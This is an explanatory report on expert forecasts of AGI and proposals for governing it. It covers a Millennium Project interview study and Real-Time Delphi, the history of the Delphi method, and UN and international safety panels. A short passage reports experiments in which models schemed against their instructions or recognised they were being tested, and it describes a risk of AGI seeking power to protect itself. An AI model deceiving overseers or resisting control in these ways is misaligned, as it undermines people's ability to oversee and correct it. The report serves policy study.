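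Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, thought AI lacked a model of what causes what and would need one to become general. Medical records, for example, can show that a patient took a drug and recovered, but working out whether the patient would have recovered without it requires a causal model. Pearl thought AGI would also need metaphors to map unfamiliar problems onto familiar ones.

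The dispute with Sutskever is over whether a network has to form a coherent picture of the world to predict text very well. If it does, more training will eventually supply what Russell and Pearl found missing. If surface patterns are enough for good predictions, a larger model might become more fluent without becoming much better at planning.

### Combined systems, brains and networks

Goertzel thought most of the components of AGI already existed. His OpenCog Hyperon system combines neural networks for recognising patterns, a logic engine for abstract knowledge and an evolutionary method that creates new solutions by varying and selecting candidates. All three work on a shared knowledge graph, a store of facts and the links between them, and a goal system directs them. Connecting these parts is difficult because a neural network's output is a matter of degree, while a logic engine needs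 definite statements.

Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington likewise wanted to unite the five main traditions of machine learning: logic, neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, statistics and reasoning by analogy. Each addresses a problem that the others handle badly. Domingos thought that even a perfect combination would fall short of human-level intelligence until some form of self-organisation emerged.

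Dale Moore, a consultant to the US Defense Department, considered imitating the brain the most promising path, and Faggella proposed that AI should learn directly from people's brains through implanted or wearable interfaces. In a submission to the United Nations, The Millennium Project also listed advances in cognitive science among the forces driving AGI, alongside political power and corporate funding. Imitating the brain is attractive because it is a working example of general intelligence, but engineers must know which features matter and may end up copying details that evolved for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

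General intelligence might also emerge from a network even if no single member has it. On Goertzel's SingularityNET, AI programs share data, hire one another for subtasks, pay in cryptocurrency and receive ratings for competence. David Kelley of AGI Lab similarly described many agents solving problems together. Such a market could be hard for any company or state to control. Goertzel counted this as an advantage, but it would also make the market hard to stop.

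### What developers built after 2023

The leading systems of 2026 come closest to a mixture of Sutskever's and Legg's answers, since reasoning models add reinforcement learning to text prediction. Reinforcement learning, Legg's method, turned out to be most of Sutskever's "something small". Mukobi's expectation that AI would handle longer tasks has held up particularly well, as time horizons have grown.

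That progress counts against the claim that language models need a new architecture to plan, at least for software. It does not settle the question for work that no program can check. Today's models also use calculators, search engines and proof checkers, which gives some support to Goertzel and Domingos. However, the language model runs the whole system, and nothing like Goertzel's shared knowledge graph connects the parts. Brain imitation and open markets of agents have contributed little to the leading models.

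As in 2023, models in early 2026 did not keep learning from experience after training, an ability the Russian participant had hoped they would gain. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that models also needed better memory.

The experts have not converged on a route either. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an unofficial summary of a Bloomberg interview, reports that in January 2026 Hassabis called LeCun's view that transformers, the networks behind language models, are a dead end "clearly wrong". Hassabis also disagreed with Sutskever, who by then was speaking of a return to an "age of research" in which larger models would no longer be enough. Sutskever's position was quite different from his 2023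 answer, although progress in the meantime had largely matched that answer.

### The dates people gave

Question 1 did not ask for a date, and only seven of the 31 answers contain even a rough one for general AI.

| Participant | What was to arrive | Answer in 2023 | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bart Selman | General AI | Possible by 2025 | 2025 |
| Former OECD expert | AGI or ASI | As soon as one to five years | 2024 to 2028 |
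| Ben Goertzel | Roughly human-level AGI | Might be just a few years | Late 2020s |
| Yoshua Bengio | Superhuman AI | Significant probability of a few years | Late 2020s |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | General-purpose AI | Perhaps 20 years or less, five not ruled out | By 2043, possibly 2028 |
| Stuart Russell | General-purpose AI | A decade or more for the ideas, perhaps another to apply them | About 2043 or later |

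Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave the only date that has clearly passed. No system in 2025 rewrote itself, so none met the project's own definition of AGI, but Selman may have had a less demanding definition in mind. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another of the 55, said of GPT-6 Astra and AGI, "I think we're there." OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him also calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks the term has become marketing.

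In 2023 Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the United Nations, said there would be no single moment when AGI arrived, because people would change their definition of it at every step. He thought people would once have classed that year's chatbots as AGI.

Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and his predicted dates have moved closer. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he thought AGI very likely within five years, in June he said three to five, and by October two to three. The far end of his range moved from about April 2031 to October 2029 in six months. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* cautions that other outlets give different figures for Hassabis's earlier views. Hassabis has also proposed a demanding test in which a system is trained only on knowledge from before 1911 to see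 whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

In 2023 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared forecasting to looking into fog, with near things clear and anything beyond about five years invisible. In October 2026 he said that perhaps only one or two years remained to prepare regulation and safety measures, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). This is a deadline for governments rather than a date for AGI, but it is hard to reconcile with a transition 20 years away. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience in November that superintelligence was closer than expected.

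Russell seems to have changed his view the most. His 2023 answer implied that the necessary ideas would not exist before 2033. Two years later, he and Bengio sat on the UN-related panel whose members all thought that AGI might well arrive within the decade. The panel's joint report is only indirect evidence of what Russell believes, but he would have had trouble agreeing to it if he still held his 2023 view.

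All these revisions are towards earlier dates. This is weaker evidence than a repeat survey of the same people would provide, because journalists mostly report famous people and striking changes of mind. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, predicted that there would be no programmers in five years, which will be easier to check. Companies still employ programmers, and the five years end in 2028.

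### Dangers and safeguards

Question 2 asked what could happen if these trajectories were governed badly or not at all. Russell and Tegmark feared that people would lose control to machines more capable than themselves. Bill Gates worried more about criminals and hostile states, and argued that a pause would hurt if only the "good guys" observed it. Domingos thought incompetent AI was the biggest danger, because it was already making poor decisions about people's lives. Goertzel feared governments, since a state that seized all AI for its military could cause human extinction.

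Question 3 was about the initial conditions and rules that would prevent a harmful superintelligence. Russell wanted mathematical proof that a system would remain safe as it changed. If that was too difficult, he would restrict AI to forms that allow such proofs, like a system that only answers yes or no, using sound logic. Goertzel cared more about an AI's early experience. He expected an AI to turn out better if it taught children and helped doctors than if it was used for spying and selling. Kelley wanted no outside oversight. An anonymous researcher at the Chinese company Jing Dong replied with a list of abilities that AGI should have, which suggests that not everyone understood the question the same way.

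Hinton said developers should run many small experiments while they still had control, because programmers quickly learn from experiments how little they understood. 虎嗅网 reports that by October 2026 he also favoured an approval system like the one for new medicines, in which a company must submit evidence of safety for independent assessment before it releases a product.

### How many developers governments would have to control

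An anonymous expert on existential risk, retired from the OECD, said the disagreement about routes matters for how governments control AGI. If AGI requires a huge increase in scale, governments need to deal only with a few large AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers. If better algorithms, better data or additions to a model like GPT-4 are enough, far more people could build it, and governments would have to police them all.

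Tallinn's proposal to cap the number of operations used in training is an example of the first case. Inspectors can measure operations, and only large data centres can perform enough of them to exceed a high cap. But a cap limits what AI systems can do only as long as more capable systems require more operations to train.

By late 2026 the evidence supported the case that a developer with large computing resources would reach general AI first. In April Hassabis named computing power as the main bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻, and few organisations could match what the largest American companies were spending on it. Additions to existing models have also mattered, as the expert expected, and adapted software improved GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3. But Astra was already one of the strongest models in the world, so its gain does not show that a small developer could have built something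 similar on GPT-4.

The two cases may also occur one after the other. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every h years, a system that costs C to train today will cost C × 2^(−t/h) after t years. With h at one year, a billion-dollar training run would cost about $31 million after five years, which thousands of organisations could afford. If a developer publishes its model's parameters or has them stolen, the wait is shorter still, because others then need only enough hardware to run the model. In that case, controlling a few companies would delay the spread of the technology, and governments would have to use the delay to prepare for many more developers.

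Having only a few developers does not guarantee that anyone controls them. When OpenAI released Astra, the US review that Brockman cited was voluntary and gave no official clearance. Constantin points out that the European Commission could evaluate a model only once it was on the market. Governments knew which company to deal with, but neither review could have blocked the release.

In reply to the last question, the former OECD expert wrote that the world would probably need a moratorium of 10 to 20 years if researchers concluded that no one could make superintelligence safe. As the computing power needed to build it fell, governments might have to ban large data centres first, then mainframes and eventually even powerful personal computers. The expert expected modern civilisation to collapse under these bans if it did not have enough time to adapt, and therefore wanted people to start working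 out how a society could prosper without digital technology.

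## A Real-Time Delphi on governing the transition

The Millennium Project's 2023 interviews produced many arguments about general AI but did not measure how many people agreed with them. For the second phase of its study, the project turned those arguments into possible rules and institutions and asked a larger group to rate them. It used a version of Delphi, a survey method that American military researchers developed to get better judgements from groups of experts.

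### How Delphi works

McKiernan (2007), in *Delphi technique*, traces the Delphi method to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly on defence. In the early 1950s, RAND wanted to forecast technology for which no scientific laws yet existed to support a calculation. Its researchers expected experts to be right more often than other people, particularly when they agreed. But Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method* that meetings of experts often went wrong for reasons unrelated to the subject. The loudest person could win the argument, and people disliked abandoning an opinion in front of their colleagues.

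RAND also studied how best to combine several opinions, using the forecasts of horse-racing tipsters because anyone can check them within a day. Olaf Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others then developed Delphi, which they jokingly named after the Greek oracle.

Gordon explains the procedure using the example of forecasting when people will first land on Mars. Each expert first names a date without knowing who else is taking part. The researchers send everyone the range of answers and ask the people with the earliest and latest dates for their reasons. One expert might expect a late landing because robots can do the same work. The researchers pass this reason on anonymously, and another expert may reply that building a settlement will require people. Everyone can then revise their date, usually over three or four rounds. Anonymity keeps rank and reputation out of the argument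 and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The feedback lets the group consider unusual opinions that are backed by good reasons.

### RAND's date for a high-IQ machine

The first published Delphi, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), included a forecast about machine intelligence. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on subjects from population to weapons, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14 or 15 people per panel replied each time.

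The automation panel first considered when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on Earth. Gordon and Helmer then replaced this with a more precise question, which asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. Panelists gave the year by which they thought such a machine was as likely as not to exist. Their median answer was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, Gordon and Helmer explained that "comprehend" meant only answering questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the middle half narrowed to between 1984 and 2000, but no machine could do this by 2000.

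The spread fell from 40 years to 16 in a single round, partly because of feedback and partly because the question had become clearer and arguably easier. This was unusually close agreement. Across the whole study, the middle half of the answers about an event *x* years away spanned about *x* years, so the typical spread for a machine expected in 1990, then 26 years away, would have been 26 years. The machine did not appear when expected.

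### Evidence on accuracy

Gordon later reviewed the 1964 forecasts and found many successes, including oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automatic translation. The failures included fusion power, weather control and a landing on Mars. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) reports that the population panel expected about eight billion people by 2100, but there were already 7.8 billion in 2020. Reviews like these mostly check whether an invention arrived and pay less attention to when. They also don't compare Delphi with other methods, and the same experts might have done as well in a face-to-face discussion.

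Delphi reliably makes people agree more. When Gordon and Helmer asked a question again, the spread of answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its earlier size. That alone is not evidence of accuracy. If everyone moves halfway towards the median, the spread halves but the median and its error stay the same. Feedback improves accuracy only if the people who know less move further than those who know more.

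RAND tested this in the late 1960s by asking groups of students factual questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Anonymous feedback improved the groups' estimates more often than it worsened them, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse. This is good evidence that Delphi can combine knowledge a group already has, but much weaker evidence that it works for questions about general AI. Students who half-remember a country's population can correct each other, but no member of an AI panel has seen a transition to general AI.

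### Delphi without rounds

The rounds of a Delphi study take a long time, and people drop out between them. In *RT Delphi*, Gordon and Pease proposed a version without rounds, which became known as Real-Time Delphi. Participants fill in an online questionnaire, and the software immediately adds their answers to the group's average or median. They can come back a minute or a month later, see their own answers beside the latest results and everyone's reasons, and change their answers.

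*Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (Gordon, 2007) reports that an early test of the method for The Millennium Project produced information about as rich as a conventional Delphi would give. Gordon invented the method he was assessing, and he assessed the richness of the information rather than its accuracy.

Real-Time Delphi loses a useful feature of the conventional Delphi, in which all participants see the same summary before revising their answers. Participants instead see different group results depending on when they join, as a reader points out in a comment on i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*. The first person to answer sees almost nothing, while the last sees what everyone else thinks before giving a first opinion. Early answers can therefore influence later ones, and people who answer early and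 never return get no feedback.

### Who took part in the second phase

The Millennium Project ran its survey from 15 November to 31 December 2023. *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (Di Berardo, 2023) invited AGI specialists, international lawyers, ethicists, social scientists, futurists and politicians, especially those who would write their own countries' AI laws. Participants could skip any question. The invitation defined AGI as an AI that can find new strategies for new problems at least as well as people can. It did not mention the ability to rewrite itself, which the project's own definition requires, so participants who relied on the invitation may have been rating rules for a less dangerous machine.

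The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in to the Real-Time Delphi and 229 of them gave at least one answer. That leaves 109 who gave none, but the same page gives 113. Later publications put the total at 335 and say all of them assessed the proposals, although about a third viewed them without answering.

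Of those who stated their gender, 76% were men. Europeans made up 39% of the panel, North Americans 22%, Latin Americans 19%, Asians 17% and Africans 3%. Latin America was much better represented than in the first phase, but Africa still had very few participants. Stuart Russell, Dan Faggella and Gabriel Mukobi took part in both phases. Jerome Glenn, Theodore Gordon and Mara Di Berardo, all of The Millennium Project, are also listed as participants, so some of the organisers may have rated their own proposals.

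The report does not state how many people rated each of the 41 possible rules, so the percentages for the rules are harder to interpret than those for the five governance models. The project counted 2,109 answers in total, including written comments. The governance models received 920 ratings, which leaves 1,189 answers for the rules. If each rating of a rule counted as one answer, the average rule had at most 29 raters. The project more likely counted each block of about seven rules as one answer, which would give nearly 200 answers per block.

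### The rules participants favoured

Participants rated each rule from 1 to 10, and the project published the share who gave it a 9 or 10. All the rules were for nonmilitary AGI. The table shows twelve of them.

| Proposed rule or feature | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off switch or prevent people from intervening | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
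| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| The governance system can address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66% |
| National licensing requires compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| A developer must prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Authorised third parties carry out unannounced inspections | 47% |
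| A UN agency can inspect AGI code at random | 40% |
| Authorities can intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Every AGI contains UN governance software | 33% |
| Software inside every AGI allows continuous auditing | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from how nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties check compliance | 28% |

Respondents most clearly supported being able to stop an AGI. Four questions covered this in different ways, and between 65% and 75% of respondents rated each version 9 or 10. Support for monitoring was weaker and depended more on the details: 55% strongly favoured software that pauses an AGI after unexpected behaviour, but only 29% strongly favoured software that audits it continuously.

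Some participants still saw dangers in an off switch. An attacker could use it, or someone could press it by mistake, and shutting down an AGI that runs a hospital could kill people. One suggested turning off individual modules instead of the whole system. That would reduce the harm from an unnecessary shutdown, but only if operators can tell which module is causing the problem.

A low percentage in the table does not mean that most people opposed a rule, because a rating of 8 counts the same as a rating of 1. The report publishes no averages for the rules. Participants also interpreted the scale differently. One gave UN software in every AGI a 7 because it seemed unrealistic, while others apparently rated how desirable a rule was. RAND's automation panel handled this better in 1964 by rating ten responses to unemployment separately for effectiveness, desirability and probability of adoption.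 The three ratings were still highly correlated, perhaps because people tend to think that what they want is likely to work.

At least one participant rated strategically, giving a 10 to monitoring for early signs of superintelligence partly because a high score "makes it more likely those discussions will happen". Gordon and Helmer had warned that a respondent who expects the results to influence events may try to influence them. The risk is greater in a survey meant to shape UN policy than in one about the date of an invention.

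The project's summary of recommendations also omits how much support each rule had. It lists continuous auditing and learning from weapons treaties beside far more popular rules. A government official who read only the summary could not tell that 28% had strongly backed one item and 75% another.

### Five models of global governance

Participants also rated how effective five international arrangements would be. They could rate several highly, since they were not choosing between them.

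The highest-rated governance model was a body of governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations, which The Millennium Project calls a TransInstitution. It would work with many narrow AI systems, each carrying out one requirement and reporting to the people in charge. The second was a UN agency for AGI that would leave some functions to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Development Programme and the World Trade Organization. The third had no central authority. AGI would emerge from the interactions of many developers, as on Ben Goertzel's SingularityNET, and no one would own it.

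Under the fourth, a treaty would put the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of internationally supervised computing centres and give every member country equal access. The fifth was a UN agency with two divisions, one for AGI and one for narrow AI, including the leading models of the time.

| Model | Raters | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed body with narrow AI systems | 179 | 51% | 30% | 19% |
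| UN agency working with other bodies | 184 | 47% | 29% | 25% |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 187 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Chips in supervised centres | 180 | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| UN agency with two divisions | 190 | 41% | 33% | 26% |

The first model's 51% is the sum of two rounded figures. The actual share is 50.3%, the smallest possible majority, since 90 of 179 people rated the model high or very high.

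The ranking is weak. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error on a share *p* of *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The margin of error for each model is a little over seven points either way, and would be about 6.5 even if all 229 people had rated every model. The first and last models are nine points apart, while the margin on the difference between two separate samples of this size would be about ten. Because mostly the same people rated all five models, the true margin on the difference could be smaller, but calculating it would require each person's ratings, which the report does not include.

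The margin also covers only random sampling error, and the project did not select its panel at random. Gordon stresses that a Delphi does not predict what a larger population, or even another panel, would answer. A different set of futurists and lawyers, or a different scoring method, could easily have changed the order of the models. If "very low" counts as 1 and "very high" as 5, the supervised chip centres average 3.07 and fall to last place, because more than a third of the raters thought they would work badly.

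The written comments help explain why no model did much better. One participant liked using narrow AI for supervision but wondered who could monitor millions of AGI developments and decisions. The participant compared the job to one person running all the world's air traffic control. Another thought narrow AI could supply performance indicators but could not judge whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle.

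Objections to the two-division agency were mostly about where to put the boundary. Officials might argue over which division was responsible for a new system, and the definitions would keep changing. The dispute over whether today's models already count as AGI suggests this worry was sensible. *AGI Background*, a later Millennium Project briefing, nonetheless called for a UN convention with separate sections for narrow AI and AGI.

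### Whether the UN could enforce its rules

Participants disagreed most persistently about enforcement. Sceptics pointed out that international bodies had struggled to control land mines, nuclear proliferation, drugs, and chemical and biological weapons. One participant noted that inspectors can at least look for those physically, while AGI would be much harder to find. Others said that the UN had no power to police sovereign states and would only drive developers into secrecy. A few wanted the agency to issue declarations and rely on persuasion.

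Supporters replied that the danger threatened all countries, so all had a reason to cooperate. One wanted every country to join the treaty, with stricter sanctions than those for nuclear weapons. Another proposed that no country should have a veto. But a shared danger does not by itself make countries comply. Each may prefer that only the others obey, especially if it thinks the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage.

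Several participants therefore suggested leaving enforcement to national governments. One used civil aviation as a model, in which each country licenses pilots, approves parts and punishes violations, and the UN coordinates the rules. Airlines have a strong incentive to accept this because they need to land in other countries. An AGI developer might have less need for foreign approval, particularly if its home market is large or its customer is an army.

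Another participant proposed such an incentive, which would give developers who volunteer for monitoring early access to the best chips. This person thought trade blocs and military alliances had more leverage than individual states. The proposal would work best while advanced AI still needs scarce hardware, and the participant wanted it to start before better algorithms removed that need.

Some participants doubted that an agency could establish that an AGI was safe, even with full access. One considered "safety" too vague for a licence and proposed starting with clearly unacceptable behaviour, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and requiring formal proof that a system would not do it. Another argued that an auditor cannot tell what an idea means inside any mind, human or artificial, and can judge only actions. If so, licensing would depend mainly on tests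 of behaviour, which may miss what an AGI does only in untested circumstances.

Two-thirds of the raters strongly supported measures against arms races, but the proposed licences applied only to nonmilitary AGI. They would not cover the armed forces, which are likely to be leading participants in such a race. One person asked how a civilian agency could control military AGI, and another expected AGI to appear first in unregulated military research. Others wanted the UN Security Council to run a parallel programme, but the US and China are permanent members, and either could veto measures against itself.

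### Decentralisation and competition

Supporters of decentralised AGI argued that open development would let everyone see what was happening and respond quickly to harmful uses. They also thought it would prevent a single company or government from gaining too much power. Opponents replied that a system without an owner would have no one to hold responsible. One expected many trustworthy but weak open systems, and a few company or government systems with enormous resources.

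This objection is hard to answer, because publishing an AGI's code does not provide the computing power to run it on a large scale. Several supporters said only that decentralised AGI would happen anyway, which is not a reason to think it would work well. The 45% may therefore include people who confused whether it would happen with whether it would work well.

Participants disagreed about chips for a similar reason. One argued that anyone with a powerful gaming computer could already develop AI and could eventually develop AGI, making supervised computing centres useless. This objection is weak for the first AGI, which will probably need a large data centre, but stronger for later copies. Others worried that the centres would attract hackers, remove the profits that pay for AI development, or leave countries outside the treaty free to build what they liked. A cheaper alternative was to track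 chip sales and electricity use.

A minority distrusted regulation in general. One participant preferred private competition and asked who would regulate the regulators. Others feared that chip controls would create black markets and that compulsory software would burden new companies. In reply, one participant recommended starting with strict rules that could be relaxed later. Another pointed to the drug industry, where a company must study its product's effects before selling it and can lose its licence if problems appear afterwards. Drug trials can be slow and expensive, but companies still compete to develop medicines. The comparison is weaker for an AGI that could cause harm during development.

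Participants sometimes replied to each other directly in the comments. When one wrote that superintelligence might emerge secretly, another answered that this was why governments needed early warning signs. But the report gives only final ratings, so readers cannot tell whether arguments like this changed anyone's mind. The 1964 report, by contrast, showed how far opinions had moved between rounds.

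### A survey of responses, not dates

The 2023 survey had no question about when AGI would arrive, although Firschein et al. (1973) had used Delphi to ask AI experts when prototypes and commercial versions of various AI products would appear. One participant in the 2023 survey, Boris Grozdanoff, volunteered a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years, but nobody asked the others whether they agreed. The invitation and the report mention experts who expected AGI within about five years, but those estimates came from outside the survey.

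The lack of a date also affects the ratings. The project expected a governance system to take about ten years to set up. A participant who expected AGI in 2028 might therefore have rated a new UN agency as ineffective because it would come too late, while one who expected AGI in 2050 might have thought the same agency would work well. Asking participants when they expected AGI would have shown how much of their disagreement over institutions was about timing.

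## Expert panels that advise the United Nations and governments

An expert panel produces a single text that its members are willing to endorse, whereas a Delphi survey reports the spread of its participants' answers. Diplomats can quote the panel's text more easily than a table of percentages, but they learn less from it about how much the experts disagree.

Three panels wrote for the United Nations or its member governments in 2025 and 2026. Jerome Glenn chaired the smallest, which reported on AGI to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA) in May 2025. The second is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Its first findings appeared that July in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). The third panel grew out of a 2023 summit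 at Bletchley Park in England, where world leaders asked for a shared body of evidence on AI. Its latest report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts.

### How a group arrives at one text

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN scientific panel with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters at the launch that 40 scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim", according to an automatic UN transcript. She said they move towards the centre, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on".

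When every member of a panel must accept a sentence, a larger panel is less likely to agree on it. If each member accepts it independently with probability *p*, all *n* members accept it with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.95, that is 63% for nine members and 13% for 40. Members can often reach agreement by making the sentence vaguer. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and someone who gives it 90% can both sign a statement that it "might well" arrive by then, but readers can't tell from the statement what each of them thought.

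In practice, large panels relax the rule. The UN panel claims only "a broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The Safety Report relaxes the rule further. Bengio, as chair, had ultimate responsibility for the text, and the writers adopted reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback but had no veto. The report lists China, India and Japan among these countries, but not the United States. Writers who don't need everyone's agreement can describe a disagreement instead of negotiating a compromise, and the Safety Report describes disagreements much more often than the other two.

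The effect of negotiation is sometimes visible in a panel's wording. The UN panel agreed to write that progress in AI "is potentially accelerating", but Ressa told reporters flatly that it is accelerating.

The three panels are also not fully independent of one another, despite their different sponsors. Bengio sat on the 2025 panel, co-chairs the UN scientific panel and chairs the Safety Report. Stuart Russell was a member of the 2025 panel and a senior adviser to the Safety Report, and two members of the UN scientific panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also advised the Safety Report. The 2025 panel cited the first edition of the Safety Report, and the UN panel cited the second. Their agreement that AI progress is rapid therefore rests partly on the same people and the same measurements.

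### The 2025 panel on AGI

The former Assembly presidents asked for a panel on AGI in a declaration from Seoul in 2024. Besides Glenn, The Millennium Project names eight members:

- Renan Araujo (Brazil)
- Yoshua Bengio (Canada)
- Joon Ho Kwak (South Korea)
- Lan Xue (China)
- Stuart Russell (UK and US)
- Jaan Tallinn (Estonia)
- Mariana Todorova (Bulgaria)
- José Jaime Villalobos (Costa Rica)

Four of the nine panel members, including Glenn, have ties to The Millennium Project or one of its funders. Todorova chairs the project's Bulgarian node, and Tallinn and Villalobos have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund the project. The panel's warning about AGI should not be attributed to the UN, because former Assembly presidents cannot commit the Assembly or its member states.

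In its report, published by UNCPGA, the panel acknowledged disagreement about when AGI would arrive, but said all its members believed it might well come within this decade. It cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies were spending, which it called by far the largest research effort in history. It also cited METR's time horizons and the growing use of the strongest models in AI research. These are better reasons to expect rapid progress than to expect AGI by 2030. Spending is an input to research, not a measure of its results, and METR's tasks were mostly software. For the automation of AI research, the panel relied on a paper on the question of whether such automation would set off an explosion in capabilities.

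The panel's terms of reference also included the claim that many AGI experts expected AGI within one to five years, so an early date was part of the panel's assignment as well as one of its findings. The unanimous statement shows that several prominent scientists considered AGI this decade a serious possibility, but not how likely any of them thought it was.

The panel listed six risks. The first was that the effects of AGI might be irreversible, because people who lost reliable oversight of it might be unable to regain it. Second, AGI could help states or terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, and swarms of autonomous weapons might become a new category of such weapons. Third, it could enable large cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals. Fourth, if a few countries or companies controlled it, it could entrench their economic dominance, cause mass unemployment and lead to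 war. The fifth risk was existential, as an AGI might develop its own goals and seek power to protect itself. The sixth was that, if governments managed AGI badly, humanity could lose its benefits, such as cures for cancer and an end to poverty.

The panel said that early signs of the fifth risk had already appeared, citing experiments in which models schemed against their instructions or recognised that they were being tested. It added that leading developers had no workable proposal for preventing such dangers with high confidence. The experiments support concern about deception, but overpowering humanity would take far more than deceiving a tester, and the panel did not explain how a model could progress from one to the other.

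### What became of the five proposals

The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures there. The Millennium Project had also tested a UN convention and a UN agency, among other ideas, in its Delphi. The table lists the proposals next to the closest follow-up in the slides Glenn showed the Council in May 2026.

| Proposal | Purpose | Nearest follow-up, May 2026 |
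|---|---|---|
| Special session of the General Assembly | Discuss benefits, risks and the other four proposals | Member states were still to request one |
| Global observatory | Track progress towards AGI and warn governments early | An AGI working group in the UN scientific panel, not yet created |
| International certification | Verify that an AGI is secure, controlled and not deceptive | A draft resolution on model laws for national AGI licences |
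| Framework convention | Set risk levels, red lines and shared benefits | A draft treaty by the Future of Life Institute, under Villalobos |
| Feasibility study for a UN agency | Examine a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency | A draft resolution for a "Committee of the Willing" to do the study |

Glenn presented all of these follow-ups as items for discussion. The Millennium Project had submitted the panel's report to the Assembly's president a year earlier and had since held briefings at UN side events and a dinner with the president. Volunteers had helped translate the report, which was available in nine languages by November 2025. The slides also list "More Club of Rome letters?", which implies that the Club of Rome, the think tank known for *The Limits to Growth*, had already sent at least one, presumably in support.

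A year of campaigning had produced drafts and meetings, but no decision by governments. Governments had committed to a scientific panel in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, before Glenn's panel reported, so the UN's newer institutions did not result from the campaign. The scientific panel tracks AI progress and can issue briefs between its annual reports, which is some of what the observatory was meant to do. In July 2026 it named possible subjects for those briefs, including the environment, child safety, courts, space and financial markets. The list was open-ended but did not include AGI.

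### The UN scientific panel's undated future

The scientific panel first met in March 2026 and, according to Ressa, wrote its text in about a month and a half. The text is preliminary, and the United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The Assembly barred the panel from military matters, so it cannot address autonomous weapons or much of what worried the 2025 panel about an arms race.

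The panel mentioned AGI only in passing, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has shifted over time, but it did outline how the technology might develop. In the short term, it expected larger models, wide use of reasoning models and early agents doing real work. In the medium term, it expected AI that understands cause and effect, coordinated networks of agents and closer integration with robots. In the long term, it expected "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and exponential acceleration.

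The panel gives none of these stages a date or a probability, so no one can check whether it was right about timing. The order of the stages is also doubtful. The Safety Report said in February that reasoning systems were already mainstream, so part of the "short term" had happened before the UN panel described it. The "long term" begins with AI contributing to its own development, and that was also under way. The UN panel itself cited an estimate that AI developers use AI to write 75% of their new code.

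The medium term also includes "mature interpretability tools and established governance frameworks", meaning reliable ways of seeing what happens inside a model and working rules for its use. The panel did not explain why these would arrive before self-improving agents, and elsewhere it wrote that evaluation and governance were not keeping pace. It seems to have included an outcome it prefers in a list of probable ones.

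The panel was more exact about recent trends. It reproduced a calculation that scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities had risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 before. It also wrote that if the growth in time horizons continued, AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. UN News' *‘The science is here’* left out the condition and said that agents "will soon" do so. The omission did little harm, since the newest models had time horizons of about a working week in METR's November results. But if the trend had been slower, the article would have given readers a wrong prediction that the panel never made.

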